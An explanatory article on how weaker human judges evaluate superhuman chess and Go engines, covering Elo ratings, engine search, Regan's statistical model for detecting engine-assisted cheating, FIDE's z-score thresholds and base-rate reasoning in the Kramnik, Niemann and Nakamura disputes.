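# Checking superhuman game engines as a case study in judging stronger systems

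## How game engines became stronger than the people who check them

A game engine is a computer program that plays a board game and scores positions. In chess and Go the best engines have outplayed every human for years, yet people still have to judge their moves. Arbiters decide whether a player has secretly copied an engine. Programmers look for an engine's mistakes and try to count them. Testers run matches to find out which of two engines is better, though they would lose to both. Anyone who oversees an AI system that outperforms its evaluators must likewise assess work that those evaluators could not produce, and board games offer a long record of attempts to do this.

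In chess, computers overtook the best human players in 1997, when Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in New York, a year after losing to him 4–2. The last major match between a human and a chess computer took place in 2006, when Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, lost to a program running on a desktop machine.

The best human Go players remained stronger than Go programs for almost twenty years after Deep Blue. Programs like Deep Blue judge positions by rules of thumb that people wrote, and according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found rules that worked for Go. The company DeepMind used machine learning instead. Its program AlphaGo learned from records of human games and from games against itself, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1.

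AlphaZero followed in December 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described a program that was given only the rules, started from random play, and reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours of training on thousands of processors. Its chess opponent was Stockfish, the program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72, under match conditions that remain in dispute.

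### What the ratings say

Chess players compare strength on the Elo scale, which takes its name from Arpad Elo. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The stronger player should collect 76 points from 100 games. That need not mean 76 wins, since 52 wins and 48 draws come to the same total. The formula also runs backwards: AlphaZero's 64 points out of 100 correspond to a lead of about 100 rating points.

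*Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2023) puts an adult beginner at about 600, a master at 2200 or more, and the elite at 2600 and above. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) listed Magnus Carlsen at 2804 in December 2026, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind. CCRL (2026), a group of volunteer testers, rated the engine Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on the blitz list it computed in May, 988 points above Carlsen's rating. If both ratings were on the same scale, the formula would predict that Carlsen would score about one point in every 300 games against it.

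Human and engine ratings share a scale only loosely, if at all. FIDE, the international chess federation, rates people on their games against other people, while CCRL's list is based on nearly two million games among 2,782 programs. The rating formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine on the list would not change any prediction about games between them. Only games between humans and engines can connect the two scales, and the last major match of that kind was twenty years ago. Ratings also differ between engine lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 for one variant of chess with shuffled starting pieces and at 3829 for another.

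Engines are now clearly stronger than the best human players. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, would match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. That estimate did not come from a match, but the program has improved since. In the developers' own tests, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 rating points over version 17, and Stockfish 19 gained up to another 44.

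### How an engine chooses a move

*Learning to Play* puts the number of possible chess positions at roughly 10^47, so no program can play everything out to the end. An engine looks some way ahead (the search) and then estimates who stands better and by how much (the evaluation). Chess engines usually give the evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. On the usual display, +150 means the engine estimates that White has an advantage worth a pawn and a half, and −150 means the same for Black. The advantage doesn't have to come from captured pieces; an exposed enemy king can be worth as much.

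Silver and colleagues describe how Stockfish produced this number in 2016. Programmers had listed features of a position, such as the pieces on the board, their mobility, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. The engine multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. This sum is badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just captured a defended pawn, the sum counts White as a pawn ahead, even though Black can take the queen on the next move. The engine therefore played out pending captures and similar tactical moves until the position was quiet, and only then applied the sum.

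The search works on the assumption that each side will choose its best move. Suppose White is considering two moves. After the first, Black's best reply leaves White at +30. The engine then finds a reply to the second that leaves White at −200. It can reject the second move without looking at Black's other replies, because this reply already makes it worse than the first. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the result of the search.

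Some search shortcuts can make an engine miss the right move. Null-move pruning, for example, assumes that making a move is better than passing. In some chess positions, called zugzwang, every available move does damage, and the engine has only simple rules for guessing when it is in one. If the guess is wrong, the search may discard the right move. Engines get much of their search depth from risky shortcuts like this, which is one reason a very strong program can still be wrong about a particular position.

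Developers added neural networks to this design in two different ways. The smaller change was to replace the weighted sum with a network and keep the search. Stockfish did this in version 12, in 2020, using a small network first used in shogi that runs fast on an ordinary processor. Its developers trained the network on the evaluations of millions of positions. Most modern chess engines follow this pattern, according to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024).

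AlphaZero gave its network a larger part. For any position the network produces a value, which is the expected result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win), and a policy, which assigns a probability to each legal move. The policy steers the search. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* sets out the procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, as a loop. The program starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position. The program then carries the value back up the path and updates the average for every move along it. At each fork on the way down, it takes the move with the highest

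Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N).

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P its policy probability, N its number of visits, N_total the number of visits to the position it starts from, and c a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well so far, and the second is larger for moves with a high policy probability but few visits. After enough rounds, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

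Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Let c be 2 and N_total be 100. A move with a policy probability of 0.60, 80 visits and an average of 0.10 scores about 0.25. A move with a probability of 0.05, three visits and an average of 0.05 scores 0.30, so the program visits it next. An untried move with a probability of 0.001 scores 0.02 if the program counts its unknown value as zero. The program may make thousands of visits to other moves before trying it, so a short search will miss it even if it is the winning move.

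The network gets its policy and value from self-play. After each training game, AlphaZero's training program adjusts the network to shrink the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first part is the squared gap between the game's actual result z and the network's value v. The second part is smallest when the policy p matches π, the distribution of visits that the search arrived at. The search improves on the network's first guess, in other words, and the network then learns to make the improved guess at once.

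Looking ahead still improves play even after training. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent network of this type on 10,000 chess puzzles without tree search. When the program played the move its policy rated highest, it solved 93.5% of them. When it looked one move ahead, evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the best, it solved 97.2%, cutting its errors by more than half.

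That network belongs to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero and Stockfish's main rival. Leela uses a large network, normally running on graphics processors, and examines fewer positions than Stockfish, which relies on speed. In the 2017 match, AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, and Stockfish now exceeds 500 million on the best hardware. Stockfish gives its evaluations in centipawns, while Leela's network outputs probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Which program is stronger depends on the event and the hardware. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (Rebel, 2026) notes that Stockfish beat Leela in six TCEC finals in a row, while Monroe and colleagues list a TCEC cup and two other TCEC tournaments that Leela won. In Rebel's 3,000-game test in *Leela the forgotten engine*, Leela scored 55.8% against Stockfish 17.1.

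Despite their differences, the two engines' judgements are not independent, because the developers of Stockfish 19 trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had scored. Stockfish may therefore have picked up misjudgements from Leela, so agreement between the two about a position is weaker evidence than it looks.

### The weaker judge's problem

In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo played its 37th move where hardly any professional would have. The English-language commentators could not say whether the move was good or bad, and one said he had thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won, and Go players came to admire the move. In the fourth game, AlphaGo made several moves that looked just as odd, but those were mistakes, and it lost.

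A weaker judge cannot tell a superhuman move from a blunder by looking at it, because both look like moves the judge would not have played. Strong players can recognise some errors, such as giving away a queen for nothing. But the moves that matter here are those where the engine's choice differs from the expert's for reasons the expert cannot see. Monroe and colleagues describe the behaviour of modern engines as "opaque even to experts".

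An expert's disagreement is weak evidence that a much stronger engine has erred. Suppose an engine errs on one move in 100 and a master disagrees with 30 of the 100. Even if the master objects to the one real error, the other 29 objections are wrong. As the engine improves, the share of justified objections shrinks further unless the master improves too.

The engine's own explanation of a move gives the judge little more help. The engine can provide an evaluation and a predicted line of play, but both come from the same network and search that produced the move. If the network evaluates a certain kind of position wrongly, it will probably also be wrong about the positions at the end of that line.

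A person can judge a stronger engine by using evidence that doesn't depend on their own skill at the game. The simplest evidence is the result. Someone who barely knows the rules can see who was checkmated, and can rank two programs that both play beyond anyone's understanding by counting results over many games. But results are little help in judging any single move. For that, the judge can use positions with known answers. Tablebases, which are databases of perfect play, hold the exact outcome of every chess position with few enough pieces. Haque et al. (2021) used them to check Leela in *Road to Perfection*, and according to Leela Chess Zero's *Overview*, the project itself uses them to correct training data.

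Most positions have too many pieces to be solved exactly. For these, a judge can consult a second engine, or give the first one far more time, and see whether the verdict changes. This is the usual practice, but the second verdict may contain the same error as the first.

A judge can find contradictions in an engine's evaluations without help from a stronger player or engine. If someone swaps the colours of all the pieces, flips the board and gives the move to the other side, the players have only traded sides, so the position's true value for the player to move is unchanged. If the engine evaluates the two positions differently, at least one evaluation is wrong, even if the judge can't tell which.

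The judge can also test the engine against an opponent whose only aim is to find a weakness. This opponent does not need to play well in general. If it repeatedly beats the engine with the same trick, the engine has a flaw, however high its rating.

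## Measuring a player's moves against an engine

An arbiter who suspects a chess player of copying an engine has an advantage over someone judging the engine itself. Because the player is human, a program far stronger than both player and arbiter can score every move. The arbiter doesn't need to understand the moves, but it is still hard to decide what the scores mean.

Two common measures are the engine-match rate, which is the share of a player's moves that match the engine's first choice, and average centipawn loss, which also accounts for how bad the other moves were. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) gives an example in which Black's queen captured on b2. The engine put White 1.14 pawns ahead after the capture and 0.95 ahead after the move it preferred for Black, so the capture lost Black 19 centipawns. The match rate counts this small mistake the same as giving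 away the queen.

*Computers choose* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) was an early attempt to rank players this way. It compared fourteen world champions, most of whom had never played each other, by using the engine Crafty to analyze more than 37,000 positions from their title matches. José Raúl Capablanca, the third champion, had the lowest average loss, but his positions were unusually simple, and players make fewer mistakes in simple positions. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Vladimir Kramnik came first.

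They trusted the match rate even less. Champions were much more likely to find the best move when it was far better than the second-best one, so a high rate could mean that the right moves had been easy to find.

Crafty was weaker than at least some of the champions it was grading. Guid and Bratko answered that small errors in its evaluations would cancel out over thousands of positions. That is true of random errors, but if Crafty regularly undervalued some kind of move, a champion who liked such moves would lose marks for each one.

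### The 2006 world championship dispute

The match rate became the basis of an accusation during the 2006 world championship match between Kramnik and Veselin Topalov. Topalov's team alleged that Kramnik was consulting an engine on visits to his private bathroom, and Kramnik forfeited the fifth game in protest. On 4 October Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, issued a press release counting how often Kramnik had played the first choice of the engine Fritz 9. ChessBase's *Silvio Danailov accuses Kramnik of using Fritz 9* (2006) reproduces it. By Danailov's count, Kramnik matched the engine on 40 of his 46 moves after opening theory ended in the second game, or 87%, and on 78% over five games. The count was careless in places. For the third game, Danailov listed 46 moves after theory, when there were only 28.

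He published no logs, so nobody could repeat the count exactly. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, ran Fritz 9 himself and posted the results as *Testing Team Topalov's Claims of Cheating at Chess* (2006). He also found a high match rate in the second game, 85%, but he judged 25 of the 46 moves to be basically forced, meaning every alternative was clearly worse. If Kramnik's roughly 39 matches include all 25 forced moves, he matched the engine on about 14 of the other 21.

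An analysis with Rybka, the best engine of the time, at first looked worse for Kramnik. In an email exchange (Buczyna and Regan, 2006), Jason Buczyna reported that 30 of Kramnik's last 32 moves in that game matched Rybka's choices, 16 of them in a row. Topalov's rate over the same stretch was 78%, which suggests that the position accounted for much of the matching. Regan found that only 11 of the 32 moves were not forced. Several moves tied for first place in five of those, and Kramnik played an inferior move in two. On the other four, he picked a single best move over a close rival. Regan concluded that there was "no determinative statistical evidence of cheating", and added that this did not prove that Kramnik had played fairly.

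His answer still depended on his own opinion about which moves were forced, and someone on Topalov's side could have disagreed. In the same exchange, he suggested a way to avoid that judgment by asking how large the gap between two moves' evaluations must be before strong grandmasters would choose the better one 68% of the time. He guessed 0.20 to 0.30 pawns. If we knew how often they would choose the better move at every size of gap, we could give each move a probability, and a forced move would be one whose probability is close to 1.

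### Turning evaluations into probabilities

Regan developed this idea into a model with Guy Haworth of the University of Reading. The model, described in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011), uses the engine's evaluation of every legal move, whereas Guid and Bratko scored only the move played and Crafty's own choice. The full list shows whether a position has one good move or five. If five moves are about equally good and the rest are bad, each of the five should get a probability of about 20%, and choosing any of them is not a mistake. The model contains no information about chess beyond these evaluations and the move actually played.

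Each move i then gets a loss δ_i, the gap between its evaluation and that of the best move. Regan and Haworth did not measure this gap in plain pawns, because human errors grow as soon as either side is ahead. *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, by Regan, Macieja and Haworth, reports that strong players who were ahead by 0.51 to 0.60 pawns made average errors almost twice as large as in level positions. Players probably stop caring about small differences once one side is ahead, since it would be odd if masters played half as well with a small advantage.

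The model therefore shrinks losses more in lopsided positions, by integrating 1/(1 + |z|) between the two evaluations. A drop from +0.20 to 0.00 counts as ln 1.2, or about 0.18, while a drop of the same size from +2.20 to +2.00 counts as ln(3.2/3), or about 0.06.

The next step turns losses into probabilities. In the notation of Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, the formula is

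p_i = p_1^exp((δ_i/s)^c),

where p_1 is the probability of the best move, and s and c are numbers that describe the player. Since p_1 is less than 1, raising it to a higher power makes it smaller, so moves with larger losses get smaller probabilities. The probabilities of all the legal moves must sum to one, and for given s and c only one value of p_1 satisfies that.

In a position with just two legal moves, the second of which loses 0.10, a player with s = 0.10 has a δ/s of 1. The exponent is then e, or about 2.72, and p_1 solves p_1 + p_1^2.72 = 1. This makes p_1 about 0.667, so the player finds the better move about two times in three. If the second move loses 0.40 and c is 0.5, then δ/s is 4, its square root is 2, and the exponent rises to e², or about 7.39. The player now chooses the better move 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. Values of s and c like these fit players rated about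 2400 to 2500 in the 2011 data. With the values fitted to players rated 1600, the chance of the 0.40 mistake would be 26%.

Economists who model choices usually make each option's probability a multiple of the best option's probability. Regan instead makes it a power of that probability, because the usual form greatly underestimated how often people play the second- and third-best chess moves. The power form underestimates this only slightly.

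Regan calls s the player's sensitivity. A small s magnifies small losses, so it describes someone who notices slight differences between moves. He calls c consistency, and a large c describes someone who avoids big mistakes. To find both for a set of games, he looks for the values that make the predicted number of engine matches and the predicted average loss equal the actual ones.

### From the fit to a rating

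A pair of numbers like s = 0.09 and c = 0.5 means little to a chess player, and it's hard to compare two people when one has the better s and the other the better c. Regan solves this by giving every fitted pair the same examination. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, uses a fixed set of positions from the world championship tournaments of 2005 and 2007 and the Kramnik–Topalov match. From s and c he computes the average loss that such a player would be expected to suffer on those positions, and then converts it with a line fitted to players of known rating:

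IPR = 3571 − 15,413 × (expected average loss).

An expected loss of 0.0689, the value for players rated 2500, converts to an intrinsic performance rating (IPR) of 2509. Because every player's expected loss is calculated on the same positions, players don't benefit directly from having played quiet games. That benefit was the problem with Capablanca's first place in 2006.

The formula's highest possible rating is 3571, for a player whose moves never lose any value in the engine's evaluation. Regan and his co-authors treat this as an estimate of the rating of perfect play, at least as measured by the engine they used, Rybka. The method records a loss even when a player is right to reject the engine's first choice, so the IPR cannot show that anyone plays better than the engine.

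In a 2024 lecture, Regan applied the method to the 1979 Montreal tournament, where Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place with 12 points out of 18. Karpov, then world champion, was known for building up small advantages, and Tal for wild attacking play.

| | Official rating | s | c | IPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpov | 2705 | 0.01558 | 0.30702 | 2625 ± 155 |
| Tal | 2615 | 0.02623 | 0.36474 | 2730 ± 185 |
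| Whole tournament | 2621 (average) | 0.04121 | 0.38525 | 2575 ± 50 |

Karpov's s is lower and Tal's c is higher, as their reputations would suggest, but the difference in style is small. In the formula for a choice between two moves, these values give Karpov a 27% chance of a slip that lowers the evaluation by 0.05, and Tal 29%. For a blunder that lowers it by 1.5, the order reverses, with 5% for Karpov and 4% for Tal.

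Eighteen games are too few to show which of the two played better. Karpov's range runs from 2470 to 2780 and Tal's from 2545 to 2915, so most of each lies inside the other. The ranges shrink with more moves. When Regan and his co-authors pooled 45,870 moves from twenty elite tournaments, they got an IPR of 2744, with a range of 2722 to 2766, against an average official rating of 2760. At the 2011 Canadian Open, where most of the strong players they examined had 200 to 400 usable moves each, IPRs varied more from player to player than ratings computed from results did.

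Regan told Goldowsky in *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* that the IPR "does not have forensic standing". He instead uses a z-score from the same model as evidence of cheating.

### Deriving the z-score

The IPR estimates a rating from a player's moves. For a z-score, Regan starts from the player's official rating, looks up the corresponding s and c, and calculates how often an honest player of that strength would match the engine in the same positions.

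Let r_i be the predicted probability that the player chooses the engine's first move in position i. Count a match as 1 and a miss as 0. The count for one position has an average of r_i, and its variance is

r_i(1 − r_i)² + (1 − r_i)r_i² = r_i(1 − r_i).

The averages add up over all positions, and so do the variances if one choice does not affect another. The standard deviation of the total is the square root of the summed variance. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write the resulting score as

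z = (observed matches − Σ r_i) / √(Σ r_i(1 − r_i)).

Suppose a player faces 250 positions, each with r = 0.55. The expected number of matches is 137.5. The variance is 250 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 61.9, so the standard deviation is about 7.9. A player who matches 170 times is 32.5 above expectation, which gives a z of about 4.1. By Regan's figures, an honest player would reach z = 4 about once in 32,000 attempts. The z-score needed to justify a penalty also depends on how many players were tested and how common cheating is.

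The 2006 dispute shows how much the individual r_i matter. In Regan and Haworth's data, players rated about 2700 matched the engine on 56% of their moves. If every one of Kramnik's 46 moves in the second game gets r = 0.56, the expected total is about 26 and his 39 matches give a z of 3.9, which looks like strong evidence of cheating. If the 25 forced moves instead get r of practically 1 and the other 21 get 0.54, the expected total rises to about 36 and z falls to 1.2. The 0.54 is the match rate in the non-forcing positions of another grandmaster game that Regan checked at the time. These numbers are rough, since they mix engines and rest on Regan's list of forced moves, but the two calculations differ only in the assumed difficulty of the moves.

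Regan computes similar scores for average loss and for how often a player's move matches any of the engine's tied best moves. All of the scores are totals, so they don't depend on the order of a player's good moves.

The independence assumption is false, as Regan himself says. Players make plans, and someone who has found the first move of a plan will probably find the second. Treating the moves as independent makes the standard deviation too small and z too large. According to *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, Regan corrects for this by lowering z by 10 to 15%, which reduces the example's 4.1 to between 3.5 and 3.7. A z of 3.54 occurs naturally about once in 5,000 attempts, which makes the result much less rare than the uncorrected z implied.

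### The screening score and the full test

Evaluating every legal move to a useful depth takes hours of computing per game, which is too slow to check everyone in a large tournament. Regan therefore begins with a faster score, the "Raw Outlier Index", which he describes in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, written for arbiters. It combines engine matches and centipawn loss and compares them with the averages for the player's rating. He puts the score on the scale of 100 tosses of a fair coin, where 50 is expected and the standard deviation is 5. A score of 65 is three standard deviations above that, with odds of about one in 750, and a score of 70 has odds of about one in 30,000. With fast enough computers, the scores can be ready within an hour of the end of play.

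The screening score is useful for handling accusations because people who check a suspect's games at home tend to inflate the match rate. An engine's top choice changes as it searches, and an accuser may count a match if the player's move was the top choice at any point. Accusers also pick out the run of moves that looks most suspicious. Regan instead runs the engine at a fixed setting and by default counts everything from move 9 to move 60.

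The differences this method has to detect are small. The expected match rate rises only from 39% at a rating of 1400 to 61% at 2800. If a fifth of positions have an obvious best move that everybody finds, the rate on the rest rises from almost 25% to just over 50%. An unusually forcing set of games can easily change a player's match rate by as much as a few hundred rating points would.

That is why Regan allows only the full test, which uses a separate probability for each move, to support a statistical judgement. He writes that a full test usually shows the player had more forced or clear-cut positions than normal, and that a screening score above 65 often turns into an ordinary z-score. In 2006 he corrected for such positions by hand in Kramnik's case.

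The screening score can also be very high without any cheating. In 2023 a player rated in the 1400s reached 75, five standard deviations above expectation, while scoring four points out of nine. Regan presents this as a natural outlier. On an exact bell curve the odds against a score that high are about 3.5 million to one, and he counts fewer than 100,000 player entries a year in prize-giving events. If the player did not cheat, either something very rare happened or, more plausibly, the raw scores don't follow the bell curve at the extremes.

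### Calibration and simulated players

Connecting s and c with ratings requires games by players of known strength. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, used all available in-person games at slow time limits from 2010 to 2019 in which both players were within 10 points of a marker rating. The markers run from 1025 to 2825 in steps of 25, with looser limits at both ends, where games are scarce. This version of the model has a third parameter for how easily a player is drawn to moves that look good at first but turn out badly on a deeper search. In his other 2024 lecture, Regan says that accounting for such moves lets the model predict an inferior move as the most likely choice in about 15% of positions and raises its rate of correct predictions by two or three percentage points.

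Once a player's parameters are set, Regan compares choosing a move to rolling a 1,000-sided die. A move with a probability of 0.55 gets 550 of the sides. If the model is sound, honest players' z-scores should follow the bell curve, with about one in 740 above 3.

He tests this on "Frankenstein Players", his name for composites made by drawing games at random from the training data. He runs millions of trials, particularly with sets of 4, 9 and 16 games, to check whether the z-scores at each rating level spread out as they should. He also uses these trials to correct for dependence between moves. Players follow plans, so their moves in a game are related, and the true spread is wider than it would be if the moves were independent. Resampling whole games shows how much wider.

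The trials are good evidence that the test seldom flags honest players whose ratings are right. They are much weaker evidence about players whose ratings are wrong, because the composites come from games that were sorted by rating. They also don't measure how many cheaters the test misses, which would require games by known cheaters. Regan answers yes to whether the model is safe for honest players, and writes "Can improve?" beside its sensitivity.

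### Engines, depth and stale ratings

How often a player's moves match an engine's depends on which engine is used. *Cheating Accusations at Corus 2007, and Before* (2007) records tests of a game between Topalov and Loek van Wely. The first runs did not support the accusation against Topalov, but then Fritz 10 matched 15 of the 17 moves tested, while another engine, Junior 10, matched far fewer. If an accuser tries five engines and reports only the highest match rate, that rate will usually look impressive.

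Engines also assign different values to the same advantage. In *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), Regan describes his trouble finding a common scale for Komodo and Stockfish. The values of s and c must therefore be recalibrated for each engine. For the Montreal tournament, Regan fitted s = 0.041 with Stockfish 11, while players of similar rating had values around 0.09 when he used Rybka 3. The ratings varied less between engines. Rybka had given the tournament an IPR of 2588, and Stockfish gave 2575.

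Search depth causes a similar problem, because two programs can differ greatly in playing strength at the same nominal depth. In their 2011 study, Regan and Haworth ran Rybka 3 to depth 13 to grade players rated 2700. They put its strength at that depth at 2650 to 2700, based on estimates by one of its designers. Today's engines have removed that weakness for human games, but it would return if anyone used the model to grade another engine.

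The official rating is the input most likely to hurt an honest player. When young players improve faster than their ratings, a good test score means only that they are stronger than their ratings show. The pandemic made this much worse because official ratings stood still while children kept playing online. Regan now adds points to these ratings using a rule of thumb he worked out in late 2020: 15 per month of lag for teenagers, 20 for ages 12 and 13, and 25 for younger children, with smaller increases above 2000. Players with adjusted ratings often make up more than half the field in large open tournaments.

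An honest junior whose rating is too low will look more suspicious with every tournament until somebody corrects the rating. Suppose the player's true match probability is 0.57 and the rating implies 0.55. On Regan's averages, that difference is worth about 130 rating points, or nine months of a teenager's improvement. Over 250 positions, the player will make five more matches than expected, which adds about 0.6 to z. Over 2,500 positions, the player will make 50 more, but the standard deviation rises only from 7.9 to 24.9, so the same error adds 2.0.

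## From an improbable score to a finding of cheating

Suppose that a player's rating is correct and the z-score is 4. An honest player does this well by chance about once in 31,574 performances. To decide a case, an arbiter needs to know how often players with such a score are honest, which also depends on how many players cheat. The score alone therefore doesn't make the player 99.997% likely to have cheated.

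If one player in 10,000 cheats and the test flags half of the cheaters, then a million performances include 100 by cheaters, of which the test flags 50. The other 999,900 are honest, but about 32 of them score above 4 by luck and are flagged too. Of the 82 flagged players, 50 cheated, so the probability that a flagged player is guilty is about 0.61. A federation that banned everyone above 4 would ban roughly two innocent players for every three cheaters.

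Treating the 1 in 31,574 as the chance of innocence is called the prosecutor's fallacy. The harm it does depends on the base rate. If one player in 100 cheats, the same test flags 5,000 cheaters for every 31 honest players, and the probability of guilt rises to 99.4%, even though the flagged player's moves are the same. The base rate is itself partly a guess, because nobody can count the cheaters who were never caught.

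Testing many players is misleading when the public hears only about the highest scores. Among 100,000 tournament entries, more than Regan counts in a year, about three would score above 4 even if every player were honest. Someone who heard about only one of those three entries would think they had seen a 1-in-31,574 event.

An investigator can also test one player many times, for example on the latest tournament, then on the last three together, then on only the games with White. Twenty such attempts can raise the chance that an honest player's z-score exceeds 4 at least once to as much as one in 1,600, though the real figure would be lower because the sets of games overlap. The ordinary z-score doesn't account for repeated checking, but some other tests do.

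### FIDE's thresholds

Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), a z-score above 5.00 in over-the-board (in-person) play, or above 4.25 online, creates a presumption that the player cheated. If FIDE then opens disciplinary proceedings, the player must prove their innocence. Investigators may also use a z-score of 2.50 or more to support other evidence of cheating.

Regan's method is the only one that FIDE has approved. It combines his three scores into one, so investigators can't report only the highest.

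The table extends the calculation above to these thresholds. It assumes throughout that half of all cheaters score above the line.

| z-score above | Honest players who reach it | Probability of guilt if 1 in 10,000 cheats | Probability of guilt if 1 in 100 cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 0.8% | 45% |
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,574 | 61% | 99.4% |
| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 82% | 99.8% |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 99.4% | 99.99% |

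In practice, fewer cheaters will reach 5.00 than 2.50. If only one cheater in ten scores above 5.00, the 99.4% in the bottom row drops to 97%.

FIDE also uses base rates to justify the two thresholds. Given the "observed rate of cheating in online chess", it estimates that the odds against fair play are about 1,000 to 1 at a score of 4.25. It considers 99% to 99.9% confidence enough for "comfortable satisfaction", the standard of proof used by the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which hears appeals against decisions by sports federations. That standard normally lies between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

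The regulations don't give the observed rate, but the odds imply one. If the test catches half of the cheaters, odds of 1,000 to 1 imply that about 2% of online players cheat at 4.25, and about one in 1,750 in-person players at 5.00. Even if in-person cheating is rarer than that, the probability of guilt at 5.00 stays above 99% until the rate falls below about one in 17,600.

The row for 2.50 shows why FIDE doesn't let that score count without other evidence. Where one player in 10,000 cheats, more than 99% of those above 2.50 are innocent. Under the same assumption about cheaters' scores, cheaters exceed 2.50 about 80 times as often as honest players do. So if other evidence has already put the probability that a particular player cheated at 50%, a score above 2.50 would raise it to almost 99%.

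The case of Kirill Shevchenko, a 22-year-old grandmaster, involved evidence of this kind. ChessBase's *FIDE announces final decision on Shevchenko's case* (2025) reports that he aroused suspicion at the 2024 Spanish Team Championship by repeatedly going to the same toilet cubicle, and that mobile phones linked to him were then found. FIDE revoked his grandmaster title and banned him for three years.

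But the other evidence has to be independent of the score. A phone found in a toilet is independent of the moves. For online games, FIDE's examples of additional evidence include video and the opinions of chess experts. A grandmaster who finds the moves suspicious is looking at the same games that produced the z-score, so an investigator who adds the two together may be counting the same evidence twice.

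FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2022), a final draft from April of that year, already had the same thresholds of 5.00, 4.25 and 2.50, the same presumption and the same burden on the player. FIDE's *Table of Changes* (2024) lists only changes of wording to those articles. The rules for accusers changed more. The 2022 draft called a false accusation "an abuse of freedom of expression" without closely defining what counted as one. The 2024 rules forbid players, officials and national federations from alleging cheating, in public or in private, without acceptable grounds for a reasonable suspicion. Players may still report a suspicion privately to an arbiter during a competition.

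### What the accused has to disprove

A presumption of cheating does not by itself convict a player. FIDE's Fair Play Commission can appoint a panel of up to three members, which weighs physical and observational evidence as well as the statistics. Unless the panel unanimously dismisses the complaint, the commission votes on whether to send the case to the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission for judgment.

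Still, the shifted burden of proof puts an innocent player in a difficult position, because nobody can prove that they received no signal during a game played two years ago. The player can challenge the calculation instead. Their rating may have been out of date, as a fast-improving junior's often is, or the model's estimate of how forcing the positions were may have been wrong.

The choice of games is another possible weakness. FIDE's presumption can rest on "a single game, or a series of games or tournaments", and the regulations do not require a correction for the number of combinations an investigator tried. Twenty attempts could raise the chance that an honest player exceeds 5.00 from one in 3.5 million to one in 175,000. That is still small, but the in-person threshold would then be only about twice as strict as the online threshold is for a single test, instead of 37 times.

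### Hans Niemann, 2022

The best-known cheating accusation of recent years was not supported by a high z-score. In September 2022 Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day. Niemann said he had cheated online at 12 and at 16, but never in person. Carlsen later said he believed Niemann had cheated more than he admitted.

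Regan tested Niemann's in-person games from the previous two years and found no evidence of cheating. In October 2022 Chess.com, the largest chess website, published a 72-page report concluding that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some of them for prize money. The two results are compatible because they concern different games. Chess.com could also use evidence that tournament arbiters don't have, such as whether a player switched to another window before moving. It found no proof that Niemann had cheated in person, though it considered some of his tournaments worth investigating further.

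A history of online cheating makes it more likely that someone would cheat in person, but nobody knows by how much. Regan's result makes it less likely, by an amount we can roughly calculate. If a test flags half of all cheaters and almost no honest players, the odds that a player cheated fall by about half when the test doesn't flag them. A reader who first thought there was a one-in-100 chance that Niemann had cheated in person should end up at about one in 200. If the test catches fewer than half of cheaters, as it would if they take help on only a move or two per game, the result should change the reader's estimate even less.

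Meanwhile, amateurs were producing far more dramatic numbers. In one widely shared video, Yosha Iglesias, a French chess master, presented games in which Niemann had an "engine correlation" of 100%. The figure came from a ChessBase tool that pools analysis from many users' engines, so a move could count as a match if any of them recommended it. This has the same problem as trying five engines and reporting the highest match rate. The games were also picked from a long career because their scores were high.

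Niemann sued Carlsen and Chess.com for at least $100 million. They settled in August 2023, and Chess.com let him back on the site while standing by its report.

### Hikaru Nakamura's streak

In November 2023 Kramnik drew attention to a run of online blitz games, with only a few minutes per player, in which Nakamura had scored 45½ points out of 46. Kramnik's evidence was a series of results, so it didn't rely on engine evaluations of the moves. However, the choice of where the series began and ended affected the strength of the evidence, and nobody had fixed either point before the games took place.

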